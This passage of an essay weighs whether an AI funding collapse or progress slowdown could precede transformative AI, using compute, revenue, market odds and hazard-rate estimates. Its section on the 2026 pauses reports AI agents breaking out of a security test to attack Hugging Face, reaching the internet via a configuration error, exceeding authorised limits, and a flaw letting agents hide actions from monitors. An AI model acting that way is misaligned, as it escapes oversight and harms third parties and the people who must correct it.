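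The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 10 of those 16 points, each of them added about 15%, enough to reach the threshold. The third step also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, and research inputs grow no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. But the 9% could also be too high, because the fourfold figure comes from employees rating their own productivity and covers only human work, while much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

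METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, apparently without faster growth in compute, which fits the idea of a strengthening loop. But Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year. Nobody has yet observed a leading laboratory whose AI systems had to make up for a fixed supply of chips.

The loop could also run for a while and then stall. AI systems are best at improving things that a program can score, such as the speed of a piece of code, and some of those gains are limited. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Phil Trammell writes in a report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. Automated researchers also need chips, so they compete for them with experiments, training and paying customers. *Efficiency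 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a newer model of AI automating research, but it leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can't settle what would happen in a collapse.

### Laboratories, staff and second-hand capacity

These calculations treat the industry as a single laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. A crash would hurt some laboratories much more than others. Google and Meta can pay for research with advertising revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI rely much more on investors.

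For now, Anthropic could survive a funding collapse much more easily than it could keep growing through one. Its flotation raised $91 billion according to The Standard, or $81.3 billion according to Huxiu. At the third quarter's computing spend of nearly $40 billion a year, the larger sum would cover over two years of computing without any revenue. It would last only about one year if computing costs kept growing fourfold annually.

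OpenAI has not had such a public sale. On 25 November, shares in SoftBank, one of its main investors, fell 14%. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) links the fall to fears that OpenAI will find it harder to raise money. If one of the leading laboratories failed, a richer company would probably buy its models and hire many of its researchers. Losing some duplicated effort would do little to slow progress, though losing some competition might slow it more.

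Staff numbers would stop growing even at the laboratories that survived. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading laboratories have been expanding their total staff two- to threefold a year, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Many employees also hold shares, so a crash would reduce their pay even if their employer didn't cut it. Those who moved to another laboratory would take their knowledge with them, but those who left AI would be hard to replace quickly.

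The internet after 2000 is the usual example of a technology that outlived its financial bubble. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars building an undersea fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought more than 60% of it for $250 million. New owners could sell capacity cheaply because they did not have to recover the original construction costs. Video sites and other services that needed a lot of bandwidth became affordable.

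Something similar could happen to the neoclouds. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had risen to almost 18% by 25 November. If companies like it failed, their creditors would want to sell or rent out the chips, and university groups and start-ups could then afford computing that they can't today. Training the largest models this way is harder. It needs many thousands of connected chips, so a laboratory would have to take over whole data centres.

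The comparison with the internet is better evidence that people would keep using AI than that the best models would keep improving at their recent pace. The internet could spread for years over fibre that companies had already laid, whereas AI laboratories have relied on multiplying their compute every year. Fibre also lasts for decades, and its owners can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. An AI chip may be worth running for only about five years, and its electricity costs money even if the chip was nearly free. Cheap second-hand chips could sustain research through a short collapse, but in a longer one someone would have to buy new chips.

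## Limits and restrictions that could slow progress while money remains

Progress could also slow while investors are still willing to fund it. The technology might reach a limit that more money can't quickly remove, or governments and companies might decide to hold it back. Under the two-part rule, either would count as a progress slowdown without a funding collapse, at least at first.

### Unreliable systems

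William Eden's 2023 forecast of a winter, which Grunewald's essay answered, rested largely on doubts about reliability. Self-driving cars had seemed nearly ready for years, but a car that can handle most road situations is still not safe enough to sell. Eden expected language models to have the same trouble. He thought that jobs that can tolerate answers that are right 99% of the time, such as helping someone talk to a friend abroad, create little of the economy's value, and that work such as writing a contract would still need a professional.

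Small error rates also add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time.

Grunewald replied that AI looks unreliable because people focus on the hardest tasks it can do and forget the ones it has mastered. In a test from about 2021, GPT-3 sorted a list of five one-digit numbers correctly in 10 of 50 attempts, and failed all 50 with lists of ten. Two years later, Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten and it sorted every one. Five lists is a tiny sample, and the wording of the prompt caused some of GPT-3's failures, since a different wording raised its score on the short lists to 38 out of 50. But the general pattern has continued. On OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, its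 agents' success rate doubled between March and October 2026.

They still failed more than half the time, though, and none of the six models that Hong tried on real work at Epoch AI met the standard for an employee. So Eden was right that reliability would remain a problem. His claim that unreliable systems can't earn much has fared worse. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), which also reports a second profitable quarter in a row. (Marcus counts only one.)

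Grunewald did share a narrower worry, that models might keep improving at tasks like those in their training but still fail at unfamiliar ones. He doubted that even this would cause a winter, because the familiar tasks cover so much useful work. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so they were clearly doing more than repeating known solutions. But an agent that attacks a program finds out at once whether the attack worked. Models got no such feedback when METR asked them to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful. Models may generalise worst where feedback is slow or depends on judgment.

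### Training data

Larger models need more training data. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) summarises experiments from 2022 in which the best model size and the best amount of training data both grew roughly as the square root of the available compute. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for about ten times the data, but buying more chips doesn't increase the amount of text people write.

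In 2023 Grunewald cited a forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text in about 2024. Paying people to write more would hardly help. He calculated that $200,000 a month would buy about 173 million words a year, or 0.016% of the text used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. One of his readers estimated that the world's academic journals might provide a one-time addition equal to a quarter of Chinchilla's training text.

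Progress sped up in 2024. Laboratories had found another source of training data in models' own attempts to solve problems. They train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. This works best when a program can check the answer, so laboratories may now be short of problems that can be graded reliably, rather than text.

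Some of that grading can only happen in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A travel-booking agent, for example, has to learn from its failures on real bookings. Its developers must wait for that data, and customers may not want the agent to practise on them. Money helps only partly. A company can run a thousand trials at once, but if each trial takes a year, the first results still arrive after a year.

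Outsiders can't see how much usable data the laboratories have left, so they would probably notice a shortage only when new models disappointed. The failed forecast for 2024 is a reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that substitutes for human text will last indefinitely.

### Power and chips

Eden also thought computing power would run short. AI was already using a significant share of the world's supply, and he found it implausible that its use could grow more than another 100-fold. Bogaart and colleagues' figures imply that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have since grown about 94-fold. Additions aren't the same as total use, but this growth came close to his limit with no sign that buyers had stopped ordering.

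Electricity and chip supply probably limit how large training runs can get. Epoch AI has estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. A far larger run might need over 40% of America's electricity and more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could realistically produce. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, it will reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level around 2029, about six years after that model's release.

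Investing News Network says that a shortage of electricity for new data centres made the 2026 build-out slower and more expensive. A missing grid connection can reduce spending as well as progress, even when investors are eager, just as late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its 2026 forecast.

### A $500 billion training run

Even with enough chips and power, the cost of training could slow progress. In a debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million and that costs then rose by two and a half orders of magnitude in five years. That is a factor of about 316, which takes $5 million to $1.6 billion. Another five years at that rate would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which Kokotajlo doesn't think technology companies could afford. If AI hasn't radically transformed the economy by then, he expects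 "a bit of an AI winter", or at the very least slower progress.

A run on that scale would need far more than $500 billion of equipment. If using the machines for six months costs $500 billion and they last five years, buying them would cost about $5 trillion. According to the forecasts cited by the European Central Bank, America's biggest technology companies will spend $5.5 trillion on all their capital investment by 2030.

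People have set ceilings on AI spending too low before. Grunewald's 2023 model assumed that spending on a single run would stop growing at $10 billion. Marcus now cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, though development covers more than one run. A reader of Grunewald's essay doubted that anyone would pay for a $100 billion run, because it would cost three times Google's research budget. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together now spend $100 billion on capital expenditure every six or seven weeks. Still, spending can't triple every year for long once it is a noticeable share of the world economy, unless AI makes that economy grow much faster.

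Progress could slow even if budgets only stopped growing. Chips would still get cheaper, and Grunewald used an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a rise of about 39% a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year instead of 15-fold. By the rough conversion used earlier, the ECI would gain about 9 points a year, little more than half the old rate and just above the 8-point threshold for a progress slowdown. If algorithms improved slightly more slowly than that, progress would meet the threshold even though companies were spending as much as ever.

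### The "winter barrier"

Each of these arguments concerns one limit. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar try to describe in general terms when an approach to AI is fragile. For a class of AI designs and a class of tasks, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar define a winter barrier as a combination of three constraints:

- **Representation:** there are functions that the designs can't express, whatever their settings.
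- **Computation:** training or searching is intractable in the worst case, or costs too much in practice.
- **Statistics:** the mathematical guarantees about performance on new data are empty, or require an unrealistic number of examples.

An approach is in a "winter regime" if at least two of these bind at once under realistic budgets for data and compute.

The perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s, is the standard example of a limit on what a model can represent. In its simplest form it has one layer, which adds weighted inputs to a fixed starting value and answers yes if the total is above zero. This version can't tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. To answer no when both are off, it needs a starting value of zero or less. To answer yes when only one is on, each input's weight must be large enough to bring the total above zero by itself. When both are on, the total is even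 higher, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes.

A second layer removes this limit, but training must then find the right weights. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that even for a network with two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. A design may therefore be able to represent an answer that no known method reliably finds.

A forecaster can't use the definition to tell when a winter has begun. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that it "fixes vocabulary, not thresholds". It leaves open which budgets are realistic and how much error is acceptable, and it describes a way of building AI rather than the funding or progress of a particular year. They also present fragility as necessary but not sufficient for a collapse like the earlier ones.

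Read literally, the definition would put today's AI in a winter regime. Training a neural network is still intractable in the worst case, and the classical guarantees are still empty for very large models. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar think modern systems appear to escape these limits because problems in practice are much easier than the worst case. Errors fall smoothly as models and data grow, and ordinary training methods tend to settle on simple solutions that also work on new data. This reading is sensible, but it means people can judge whether a constraint binds only by seeing whether the systems work.

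The number two is also a choice, not a mathematical requirement, because each constraint produces its own kind of failure by itself in the argument for the main proposition. The better reason to worry about combinations is practical. A laboratory can use extra compute to generate data when data is short, or look for better data when compute is short. If training budgets levelled off around 2030 and good training problems were also scarce, neither remedy would be easily available.

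### Sceptics of continued scaling

The main regularity behind large models already contains steep diminishing returns. A formula from 2020, which Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar reproduce, gives a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as approximately

loss = (a/N)^0.076 + (b/D)^0.095 + c

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and a, b and c are constants. Making the model ten times larger reduces the first term by only 16%. Halving that term takes a model about 9,000 times larger.

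In a series of essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that many recent gains came from using more computing for each answer. A company pays for training once, but for this extra computing every time someone uses the model. In a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found his own company, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy. LeCun thinks a system that learns mainly from text can't acquire the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. He wants to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and his company stands to gain if he is right.

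People who thought progress was already hitting a wall have a poor record. In 2023, one of Grunewald's readers saw a slowdown because GPT-4 had arrived nearly three years after GPT-3, while earlier versions had come about a year apart. The best ECI score has since risen by 48 points. Even forecasters who expected fast progress have been surprised. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had thought a model would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before it could automate coding. He cut that to one-year tasks because a new Claude model had impressed him.

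Grunewald's example of a wall was a GPT-5 that used far more compute and data than GPT-4 but was not very impressive. The actual GPT-5 did not test this as he described, because OpenAI improved it mainly in the later stages of training, but it still set a record. That result is evidence against the idea that progress had stopped, but weaker evidence about whether simply making models larger would have worked.

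The benchmark record is weaker evidence against Ord than against those earlier sceptics. Capability has risen steadily while compute has multiplied every year, as one would expect if each step requires more compute than the last. Ord's forecast is about when the steps become too expensive, and it is too early for that to have been proved wrong. LeCun's claim is harder to test with benchmarks, since a system could score very well on written tasks and still lack the abilities he has in mind. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which is at least compatible with his view.

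If either is right, funding might continue for some time. Grunewald thought in 2023 that investors were mostly paying for useful products rather than betting on TAI, so they wouldn't necessarily leave if it didn't arrive. But deals then were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is much less clear that today's models alone could justify a trillion dollars of capex a year.

### Regulation and war

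Governments can slow AI by restricting data centre construction and chip exports. Data centres' use of power and water became an important issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and Investing News Network expects Democratic gains in Congress and the states to increase the chance of rules that slow construction. American export rules can have a quick effect abroad. Days after the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, banks paused a large loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre.

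Restrictions in one place may just move construction elsewhere. Limits on research would need broader support, which neither of the two leading AI powers offered in September. Donald Trump played down the risks, while China dismissed calls for slower development as "fearmongering", according to Mint's *US market crash*.

A war over Taiwan could do much more damage. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, many of them in Taiwan, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Eden expected any great-power conflict to target that supply chain. If the factories stopped, companies would keep the chips they had but couldn't add many more, and progress would slow roughly as in the earlier calculations with frozen compute.

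Grunewald imagined the United States and China destroying each other's chip factories, which might make AI laboratories a poor investment. One reader replied that governments usually spend more on research in wartime and might see AI as a weapon. Grunewald conceded that they might also invest heavily in rebuilding the factories. In that case, spending on AI could reach a record while progress slowed sharply. In 2023, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. No such conflict occurred by then, but a later one could still destroy the factories.

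### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training while it tightened security. It stopped some training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Anthropic also suspended some of its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

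| Company | What it stopped | For how long | By early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer | No longer pause known |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
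| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Epoch AI has tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. This is close to the problem Eden described, except that OpenAI worried about the model's mistakes because the model was so capable.

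OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. Monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do only about 83% as much of the monitored work. But if its supply were growing fivefold a year, about six weeks of growth would make up the difference.

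The two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all AI progress had stopped for those days, the best ECI score would have been only about one point lower, which is less than the uncertainty in one model's score. Other companies didn't stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's hurry, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record less than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

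To meet the progress half of the two-part rule, a pause would have to be far longer and include every leading laboratory. At the recent rate of 16 points a year, progress would have to stop for more than half of each of two consecutive years. A single halt of a little over 12 months could be enough if it began around the middle of the first year and companies didn't release a backlog of better models when it ended.

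More accidents could lead to more pauses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs by late October. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So far it has dealt with each problem in weeks. If an accident caused deaths or very large losses, governments might impose a much longer halt, and there is no precedent for estimating how long it would last.

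### The September sell-off

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed giving permanent outside evaluators employee-like access, coordinating safety standards among the leading companies, and seeking international cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*, he was asking companies to allow more time for testing and safeguards, not to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

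AI shares fell around the world on the following Monday, 14 September. Nvidia lost 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that, in early trading, an index of American chip companies was down 6% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, was down 7.6%, while Meta and Amazon were down a little over 1.4%. Investors seem to have been more worried that AI companies would order fewer machines than that customers would stop using AI.

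The essay wasn't the only cause. Markets also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. SoftBank fell 11%, and its shareholders had a separate reason to sell because Altman had just ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026.

Chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. At the end of October, the four biggest spenders' planned capital spending for 2026 was no lower than in the spring. Chip shares fell much more in November because of other worries, mainly about debt and returns.

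### Whether a chosen slowdown is a winter

One argument for calling a deliberate slowdown a winter is that two years without a higher best score would delay TAI whether researchers had run out of ideas or were holding back finished models. Another is that earlier slumps also involved political decisions, such as the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted what the Pentagon could fund regardless of how well AI research was going.

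A deliberate slowdown could also cause a financial collapse. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, asked in The Straits Times who would pay for the infrastructure if the AI race slowed materially, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain. A safety agreement could bankrupt a neocloud that had borrowed to serve ever larger training runs, just as disappointing models could.

However, people's beliefs about AI are very different from those of the late 1980s. Customers abandoned expert systems then because the systems were more trouble than they were worth. OpenAI paused training in 2026 because it feared that its models could do too much. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI really want to shape regulation to keep out competitors. Even if he is right, companies don't try to keep competitors away from a technology they expect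 to fail.

Revenue could also hold up during a pause. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause would not slow growth materially. He may be right about sales for a year or so, but his claim is less convincing for companies whose valuations depend on much better models.

TAI might even arrive during a slowdown. Kokotajlo now proposes Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks the world would still change enormously under it, with economic output potentially doubling every year, far above the 30% growth in the strictest test of TAI. He isn't predicting this, but if it happened, counting every slowdown as a winter could mean recording that a winter came before TAI, even though the world was being transformed.

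It makes more sense to call a chosen slowdown a winter only if funding collapses too. How easily work restarts is a good test of whether belief in AI has survived. OpenAI could resume training after 11 days because it still had its money, chips and staff. After expert systems failed, interest in AI kept falling for two decades, and no company could have ended the slump by announcing that it was over. A pause of several years would be harder to classify, because loans would fall due before better models could help repay them, some researchers would find other work, and investors who had agreed to wait might lose patience.

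## How likely a winter is to come first

The chance that a winter comes before TAI depends on how often winters start and how soon TAI is likely to arrive. If the yearly chance of each stays constant, a short formula combines the two.

### The formula

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate for a winter h_W and the rate for TAI h_T. Then

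P(winter first) = h_W / (h_W + h_T)

To see why, consider any day before either event. A winter might start that day or TAI might arrive, and the ratio of those two small chances is h_W to h_T. If neither happens, the ratio is the same the next day. So whenever the first event occurs, the chance that it is a winter is h_W / (h_W + h_T).

Most forecasts give a chance by some date instead of a yearly rate. If p is the chance of the event within t years, the constant rate that matches it is

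h = −ln(1 − p) / t

The first formula also sets no time limit. The chance that a winter comes first and within t years is that formula's result multiplied by 1 − e^(−(h_W + h_T)t), the chance that at least one of the two events has happened by then.

### Grunewald's forecasts

In spring 2023 Grunewald gave a 5% chance that yearly investment in AI would halve by 2030, or about 0.75% a year. In the same essay, a simple model of computing power gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2040, or about 4.1% a year. Together, these rates imply about a 15% chance that a winter comes first (0.75 / (0.75 + 4.1)). Grunewald did not make this calculation, and it extends his winter forecast well past 2030. By 2040, the same rates give about a 9% chance that a winter has come first, 47% that TAI has and 44% that neither has happened.

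The 15% depends heavily on Grunewald's assumption that 10^35 calculations, at 2022 levels of efficiency, would be enough to train TAI. He thought this more than 50% likely. If the probability were exactly 50%, and TAI could come no other way, the chance of TAI by 2040 would drop to 25% and the chance of a winter first would rise to about 30%. He also tried a much lower requirement, taken from a Metaculus forecast, and got a median date of 2029 for TAI, which lowers the chance of a winter first to about 6%.

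### Base rates

Past winters offer another way to estimate h_W. AI has existed as a field for about 70 years, counting from 1956. It has had one winter in that time, or two if the 1970s count, which gives a rate of 1.4% or 2.9% a year.

Both rates are slightly too low, because a new winter can't start during an old one. Excluding the years of the two-decade slump that Haigh describes gives one winter in 50 years, or 2%. Excluding the years popularly assigned to the two winters gives two in about 58 years, or 3.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different, since a single event in 70 years is statistically compatible with anything from under 0.1% to about 8% a year. Both slumps also happened when a few government agencies paid for much of the research, which is no longer true.

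Large falls in investment are more common than winters. Stanford HAI's total for corporate investment has fallen severely once since 2013, and whether it had halved by its low point in 2023 depends on the price index used. Under Grunewald's one-year rule, there has therefore been either no case or one in 12 years, a rate of either 0 or about 8% a year. Under the two-year rule, there has been none. Within single areas of AI, funding more than halved in 14 of the 84 yearly comparisons that Huxiu published, or one in six. Falls in other industries, such as telecoms after 2000, can't be used to estimate a rate, because people remember those industries for their busts.

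Stock market crashes are even more common. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), a column on the news site bdnews24, describes "Crying Wolf", a study by academics at Cambridge and London Business School. They used language models to analyse 795,964 Economist articles published over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, while the actual frequency was about 5.7%. If crashes are spread evenly, that is one every eight or nine years. Most crashes since 1956 did not bring an AI winter.

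### Bets on a crash

Very few published forecasts are about an AI winter, which limits their use in estimating how likely one is. Their advantages over a count of past winters are that they reflect current conditions and that some forecasters have staked money on them.

Remmelt (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, offered LessWrong readers a bet on 8 April 2025. If an AI market crash came within a year, the other person would pay him $25,000; otherwise he would pay them $3,125. He had not decided what would count as a crash, and asked whether a 40% slump in venture funding for AI start-ups or a 30% slump in chatbot subscriptions would do. One reader called it confused to offer odds without a threshold. The $3,125 was also slightly too low for the stated odds. Odds of 1:7 imply a 12.5% chance of a crash and would require him to pay $3,571. At $3,125, the bet breaks even if the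 chance of a crash is 11%.

Another reader thought a crash of the whole stock market was already more likely than one in seven, so anyone offering those odds on an AI crash must be optimistic about AI. But in the comments on *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt put the chance of a crash that year at about 40%, though without precise criteria. He had offered longer odds because he hoped someone more confident in AI would accept them. The odds offered in a bet therefore reflect what somebody might accept, and can be far from what either side believes.

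The offer led to a bet in May with a trader and forecaster named Marcus (not Gary Marcus, the critic of the AI industry). Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a 16.7% chance. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly a quarter, and later at one in eight. Marcus put it at about 4%. At least two of three things had to happen:

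- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

By early 2026, both AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years, so Remmelt could no longer win. In the LessWrong comments, one reader worked this out from press reports, and Marcus said he had already asked for payment. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold.

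The result is good evidence that customers kept paying for AI, but much weaker evidence about investment. Remmelt thought a crash was most likely in investment and that subscriptions might largely hold up, in which case he would have lost the bet despite being right about the crash. Nvidia's shares nearly halved in autumn 2026, although its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

### Prediction markets

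Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, a market where people bet real money, opened in November 2025. It pays out if at least three of six events happen within 90 days of its deadline at the end of 2026:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- A fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of an H100 chip stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.
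- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its high.

Polymarket traders put the chance of the AI bubble bursting in 2026 at 23% in mid-May. It was still 22% in late July, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. By 10 October, with the stock market still near its record, it had fallen to 6%, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported. Most of the drop came from there being less time left in the year, rather than from traders becoming more confident in AI. A 23% chance over seven and a half months is a rate of about 41% a year, and at that rate the chance for the rest of the year would have been only about 9% on 10 October.

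The market then came much closer to paying out than one would expect from the 6% figure. On 20 November, Nvidia closed 47% below its high, Broadcom 37% and TSMC 35%, according to figures in *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos* (Richter, 2026). The main index of American chip shares was down 45% by 1 December, so the semiconductor fund had probably met its condition. By then Nvidia had recovered to nearly 40% below its peak, but it had come within a few percentage points of meeting another condition. Traders could therefore have come close to declaring the bubble burst during a year of record AI spending.

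Odds from before the drop are also out of date. Kalshi's odds that the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026).

Manifold's play-money markets gave higher probabilities in spring 2026. One on whether the AI bubble would pop before 2028 stood at 39%, and a looser one covering only 2026 was at 25%. Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble*, at 65%, requires only that economists come to agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade, which could happen without a crash. The "Crying Wolf" study similarly puts the chance that the US stock market was in a bubble at the end of September at up to 97%, higher than its estimate for the dot-com peak.

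The only forecast here that directly concerns a winter before AGI is informal. A reader who answered the 2020 LessWrong question put the chance at 70%, but added that they would probably defer to a better average of other people's views.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong reader | 2020 | People commonly speak of a new AI winter before AGI | 70% | Open |
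| Grunewald | Spring 2023 | Yearly AI investment halves by 2030 | 5% | Open |
| Remmelt | April 2025 | AI market crash within a year, undefined | 12.5% from the odds; his own guess for 2025 was 40% | Replaced by the next bet |
| Remmelt and Marcus | May 2025 | Two of three revenue collapses by the end of 2026 | 16.7% from the odds; 25% and 4% by their own estimates | Remmelt can't win |
| Manifold | March 2026 | Large fall in big technology shares during 2026 | 25% | Open |
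| Manifold | April 2026 | Press reports a burst, with lower shares or funding, before 2028 | 39% | Open |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Economists agree that AI companies were overvalued this decade | 65% | Open |
| Polymarket | May 2026 | Three of six signs of distress by the end of 2026 | 23% | Open |
| "Crying Wolf" study | September 2026 | The US stock market is in a bubble | Up to 97% | No agreed test |

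The table leaves out Anthony's 2018 "AI winter index" because its forecasts were index values, which can't be read as probabilities.

### Why these odds cannot be averaged

The chances in the table can't be meaningfully averaged because they are for different events and deadlines. Some are about falls in share prices, some are about falls in revenue, and one is about economists' opinions. The deadlines range from a few months away to whenever AGI arrives. Converting the chances to yearly rates adjusts for the deadlines but makes the differences between events more obvious. Grunewald's forecast is 0.75% a year and Polymarket's in May was about 41%, more than 50 times as high. Both could be reasonable, because chip share prices fall by half far more often than worldwide AI investment does.

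Even markets on what seems to be the same question may not be comparable. Manifold's ten-day rule exists because its creator couldn't interpret the prices of several existing markets. Their criteria were subjective, so a price of 30% could mean that traders doubted a crash would happen, or that they doubted the judge would call it one.

Odds on a crash still give a rough ceiling on the chance of a funding collapse, because worldwide spending on AI is unlikely to halve without a severe fall in AI shares. Shares often fall without a collapse in spending, though. Manifold's market gives a 39% chance of the kind of burst it describes. If one in five such bursts led to a funding collapse, the chance of a burst followed by a collapse would be about 8% by the end of 2027, or nearly 5% a year. The one in five is a guess, and there are too few cases to estimate it well.

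### The winter rate after autumn 2026

The fall in share prices is modest evidence of a coming winter, and the financial weaknesses behind it are stronger evidence. Globes' *החששות מבועה וההשוואה ל-2008* (roughly, "Fears of a bubble and the comparison with 2008") reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $202 billion in cash on property and equipment in the third quarter, $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave had contracts worth more than $130 billion but also more than $66 billion in debt and lease commitments. Iren's net debt rose from $216 million to more than $4.4 billion in a single quarter.

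AI companies also depend on each other's money. More than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms, according to Bank for International Settlements figures cited by Martin in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* Independent investors might make up for one another's losses, but these companies could all have to stop investing at the same time. Martin also expects much tougher rules on data centres after the November votes.

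Orders, however, had not fallen. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Globes. The "Crying Wolf" study also gives two reasons to discount some of the press alarm. Journalists have overstated the risk of a crash by a factor of more than three. Unusually intense warnings do tend to precede poor returns on the Nasdaq, but the dot-com bust probably accounts for much of that pattern.

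A rate of 3% a year is a reasonable starting point given the history, and the financial weaknesses justify a higher rate for the next few years. A rate of 10% would mean a 39% chance of a funding collapse within five years. That rate is hard to rule out, but it is well above anything in AI's own record. The rate should be lower under the two-part rule than under Grunewald's, because the two-part rule requires spending to stay at half its peak for a second year.

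### Current forecasts of TAI

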